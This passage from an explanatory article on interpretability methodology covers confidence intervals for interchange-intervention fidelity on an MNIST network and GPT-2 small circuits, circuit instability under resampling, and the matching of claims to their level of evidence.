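Suppose 1% of swaps are of a rare kind, half of these fail, and all other swaps succeed. The true error rate is 0.5%. If $\alpha$ is 0.3 and the search concentrates on the rare kind, 1,000 tests will include about 307 rare swaps instead of 10, and about 15% of all tests will fail. Each rare swap gets a weight of 0.033 and each ordinary swap a weight of 1.43, so the weighted average error is again 0.5%.

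A sampler that learns from earlier failures didn't save any tests in Asiaee's own comparison, which ran each sampler five times. For an abstraction with a fidelity of about 0.55, proving that it was below 0.70 took a median of 88 tests with ordinary sampling and 118 with the learning sampler. For one with a fidelity of about 0.92, certifying 0.90 took 1,217 and 3,800 tests. Almost half of the swaps failed in the first case, so failures were easy to find without learning. The method should help most when failures are rare, which this comparison didn't test.

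Asiaee's guarantee also covers only a search among interventions, and it still requires the base inputs to come from $D$. A class of inputs where the abstraction may fail, such as questions about the middle of a long list, therefore needs a separate test with its own interval.

### The same abstraction at two strengths

Asiaee's main experiment used a small network that recognises handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard image dataset. The network's second hidden layer has 512 units, and the high-level models were simplified copies of the network that kept 64, 128 or 256 dimensions of that layer. These copies have no named variables, so they explain less than the adder's S = a + b, but researchers test them the same way. Each test runs the network and a copy on one image, replaces some of the retained values with those from a second image, and checks whether the network and the copy choose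 the same digit.

The intervention strength here is the chance that any one retained value gets replaced. These are the results for copies that kept 256 dimensions.

| What the copy keeps | Fidelity at 10% | Fidelity at 50% | Tests to certify 0.90 at 10% (simple) | Tests to certify 0.90 at 10% (betting) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units with the most variable activity | 0.990 | 0.689 | 1,141 | 64 |
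| Combinations of merged units | 0.984 | 0.559 | 1,219 | 93 |
| Random units | 0.954 | 0.521 | 3,549 | 249 |

At 50%, the margin was ±0.046 after 5,000 tests, and none of the twelve simplified copies could be certified at 0.90. The abstraction would look almost perfect in a paper that reported only the first column and poor in one that reported only the second.

We have reason to distrust both columns. When half of the values come from another image, the layer is in a state that probably no single image produces, and small differences between the models can change the predicted digit. When only a tenth of the values change, the network probably keeps its original answer most of the time, so two models that merely agree on ordinary images would score well. Asiaee recommends reporting results at several intervention strengths, which seems right because neither of these two suits every purpose.

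The choice of measure also affects the fidelity score when the intervention is strong. In another test at 50% strength, Asiaee found a fidelity of 0.674 by comparing the chosen digits and 0.578 by using a capped KL divergence between the models' probabilities. At strengths of 20% or less, the intervals for the different measures overlapped.

### Certifying circuits in GPT-2 small

A second experiment applied the method to GPT-2 small and the task of completing sentences about John and Mary. Here the claim is that certain attention heads produce the behaviour, so there is no separate high-level model. Asiaee ran the network on an altered prompt, restored the chosen heads' activations from the original prompt, and measured how much of the preference for the right name came back. If $g$ is the logit difference between the two names, the score is

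$$\Delta=\frac{g_{\text{restored}}-g_{\text{altered}}}{g_{\text{original}}-g_{\text{altered}}},$$

with values below 0 counted as 0 and values above 1 counted as 1.

Circuits with between 3 and 13 heads had average scores from 0.959 to 0.972. For the 13-head circuit, betting certified a score of at least 0.90 after 102 tests and at least 0.95 after 357. The simple sequence took 1,875 tests to certify 0.90 and hadn't certified 0.95 after 2,000. Across both experiments, betting typically reduced the number of tests by a factor of 10 to 30, which is useful because every test requires running the whole network.

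The smallest circuit already scored 0.964, so the other ten heads add little by this measure. But the score is capped at 1, so it would record a circuit that prefers a name more strongly than the network does as a perfect match. When Nainani and colleagues isolated a circuit for this task and repeated Mary's name, the circuit's preference for her name was 2.59 times as strong as the network's.

Choosing the best result from many also makes an interval misleading. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, so with a 95% interval for each, about seven could miss the true value by chance. The usual correction divides the permitted 5% error rate by the number of candidates. By Hoeffding's formula, keeping the intervals the same width then takes only about 2.3 times as many tests per head.

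### Matching the wording to the evidence

A researcher can measure a score precisely and still overstate what it shows. In *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) sort evidence into three levels and ask that no claim exceed the level of its evidence. Their main example is a language model that refuses harmful requests.

| Level | Evidence | Supported claim | Unsupported claim |
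|---|---|---|---|
| Observational | Activations in a layer predict whether the model will refuse | Refusal can be decoded from this layer | The layer computes refusal |
| Interventional | Changing the activations changes how often the model refuses | Changes here affect refusal under the tested conditions | This is the refusal mechanism |
| Counterfactual | For one harmful prompt that the model answered, a particular change would have made it refuse | The change would have worked in that run | The change would work on other prompts |

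A pilot study compared the wording of 186 claims from 50 papers with the methods behind them. In 53.5% of cases, readers could take the wording to mean more than the evidence supports. For example, a paper might show that changing some components affects the output and then call them "the circuit", which implies there is no other. The percentage is a rough guide. A language model did the labelling with human oversight, and it treated "may encode" the same as "encodes". Leaving out conventional phrases such as "the circuit" lowers the figure to 47%, and an automated repeat with the same language model gave 42%.

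Joshi and colleagues count interchange interventions as counterfactual evidence in their checklist but as interventional evidence in their labelling guide. Interventional is the safer label for an IIA score, because the score is an average over many pairs of inputs. For a single run, counterfactual evidence is easier to get from a network than from a patient, because a researcher can rerun the same prompt with one activation changed. It is much harder to show that a mechanism is the only one, or that it operates on other prompts.

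Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, want researchers to list the assumptions that connect a score to a causal claim, and to say what finding would count against each. For IIA, one such assumption is that the search for an alignment found something in the network instead of constructing it. Lin and Liu picked ten papers by hand to examine, and none had a section on such assumptions. *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (2026) similarly argues that researchers should not assign a role to an attention head until they have tested that role with matched interventions, even if the head affects the behaviour and carries readable information.

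### When a new sample gives a new circuit

Asiaee's intervals measure the uncertainty in a fixed explanation's score. But the explanation itself can also change when a researcher repeats the search. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, ran automated circuit searches on GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B, using the names task, the later-year task and subject-verb agreement. For each, they made 100 new datasets by drawing examples at random from the original, with repeats allowed, and searched again.

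Overlap here is the number of connections that two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. The average was 0.561. At that overlap, two circuits of equal size share about 72% of their connections. With paraphrased prompts, the average was 0.799.

Changing the settings of the search had a larger effect. In one of the Llama models, two searches on the later-year task returned circuits with 28 and 10 connections, only three of which were shared. The circuits were still about equally accurate, disagreeing with the full network on 19% and 20% of inputs. Someone who ran only one of these searches would have had no sign that the other circuit existed.

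The connections that a search finds can change partly because a connection's importance varies from one input to another. When Méloux and colleagues measured importance exactly in GPT-2 small, its standard deviation was often about half its average. With a common fast approximation, the standard deviation was often larger than the average. A search keeps connections whose average importance is above some cutoff, so a small change in that average can add or remove a connection. Changing the strength of the intervention, by adding more or less noise to the input, also changes which connections look important.

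Different circuits can implement the same mechanism, as Bayat Makou and colleagues found for rare and common words. Instability is therefore a reason to write "a circuit" instead of "the circuit", but it doesn't show that the circuit is wrong. Méloux and colleagues recommend reporting the average overlap across at least 100 resampled datasets. They tentatively suggest 0.8 as the minimum for calling a circuit stable, though their own average was only 0.561.

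One response is to design the search to give stable results. *Certified Circuits* (2026) describes a method that leaves out uncertain components and guarantees that the resulting circuit stays the same after a limited number of changes to the dataset. The guarantee does not cover changes beyond that limit, and the paper warns against reading a certified circuit as a complete account of the model's behaviour.

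Running the whole procedure on a network that can't contain the mechanism is another useful check. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after a brain-imaging study in which a dead fish appeared, under a standard analysis, to respond to photographs of people. The equivalent for a neural network is to randomise the weights and repeat the search. Versions that need less compute randomise only one block of the network or shuffle the labels. Twenty such controls are enough to show, at the usual 5% level, that the real network's score is unlikely to be a product of the method.

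### A model statement

Several of these works include checklists that overlap a good deal. Asiaee asks researchers to report the two distributions, the measure and a confidence sequence, as well as how they searched for failures, including the value of $\alpha$, and whether the intervals allow for choosing among many candidates. Joshi and colleagues ask for the level of evidence, the alternatives that remain and the limits beyond which the claim doesn't apply. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) ask researchers to define the network and behaviour before they start, then report failures and unexplained behaviour along with the favourable scores.

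The table below combines these requirements for Asiaee's best MNIST result. The last three rows contain proposals that go beyond the checklists.

| Item | Statement | Source of the requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Network | A network with two hidden layers of 512 units, over 98% accurate on MNIST | Barez and colleagues |
| Behaviour | Choosing a digit from 0 to 9 | Barez and colleagues |
| Alignment class | Each of the 256 most variable units in the second hidden layer stands for itself, with no trained alignment | *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* |
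| Inputs | Random pairs of MNIST images | Asiaee |
| Interventions | Each retained unit has a 10% chance of taking its value from the second image | Asiaee |
| Measure | Share of swaps after which both models choose the same digit | Asiaee |
| Interval | Estimate 0.990; at least 0.95 with 95% confidence, certified after 252 tests | Asiaee |
| Selection | One of twelve simplified copies; the interval isn't corrected for choosing the best | Asiaee |
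| Level of evidence | Interventional | Joshi and colleagues |
| Known failures | Fidelity falls to 0.689 ± 0.046 when each unit has a 50% chance of replacement | Barez and colleagues |
| Untested regimes | Distorted images, unfamiliar handwriting, other layers, retrained networks | Scope from Joshi and colleagues; naming each regime is a proposal |
| Score on swaps that should change the digit | Not reported | Proposal |
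| Score for the worst digit | Not reported | Proposal |

The last two rows cover swaps that don't change the answer and averages that hide poor results on a class of inputs, two weaknesses described earlier. Writing "not reported" in those rows is still useful, because the next researcher then knows what to measure. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) suggests publishing the components, interventions and results in machine-readable form so others can recalculate the scores.

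The statement ties a result to the conditions of the test, so a reader who wants to use the simplified copy on blurred photographs of digits can see that nobody has tested it on them.

A statement of this kind cannot settle whether the measure captures the mechanism. Asiaee likewise distinguishes estimating a quantity from asking whether it is the right one. For example, a confidence sequence would have certified the false carry variable in Llama's addition with a score close to 1, and more tests would only have narrowed the interval around that score.
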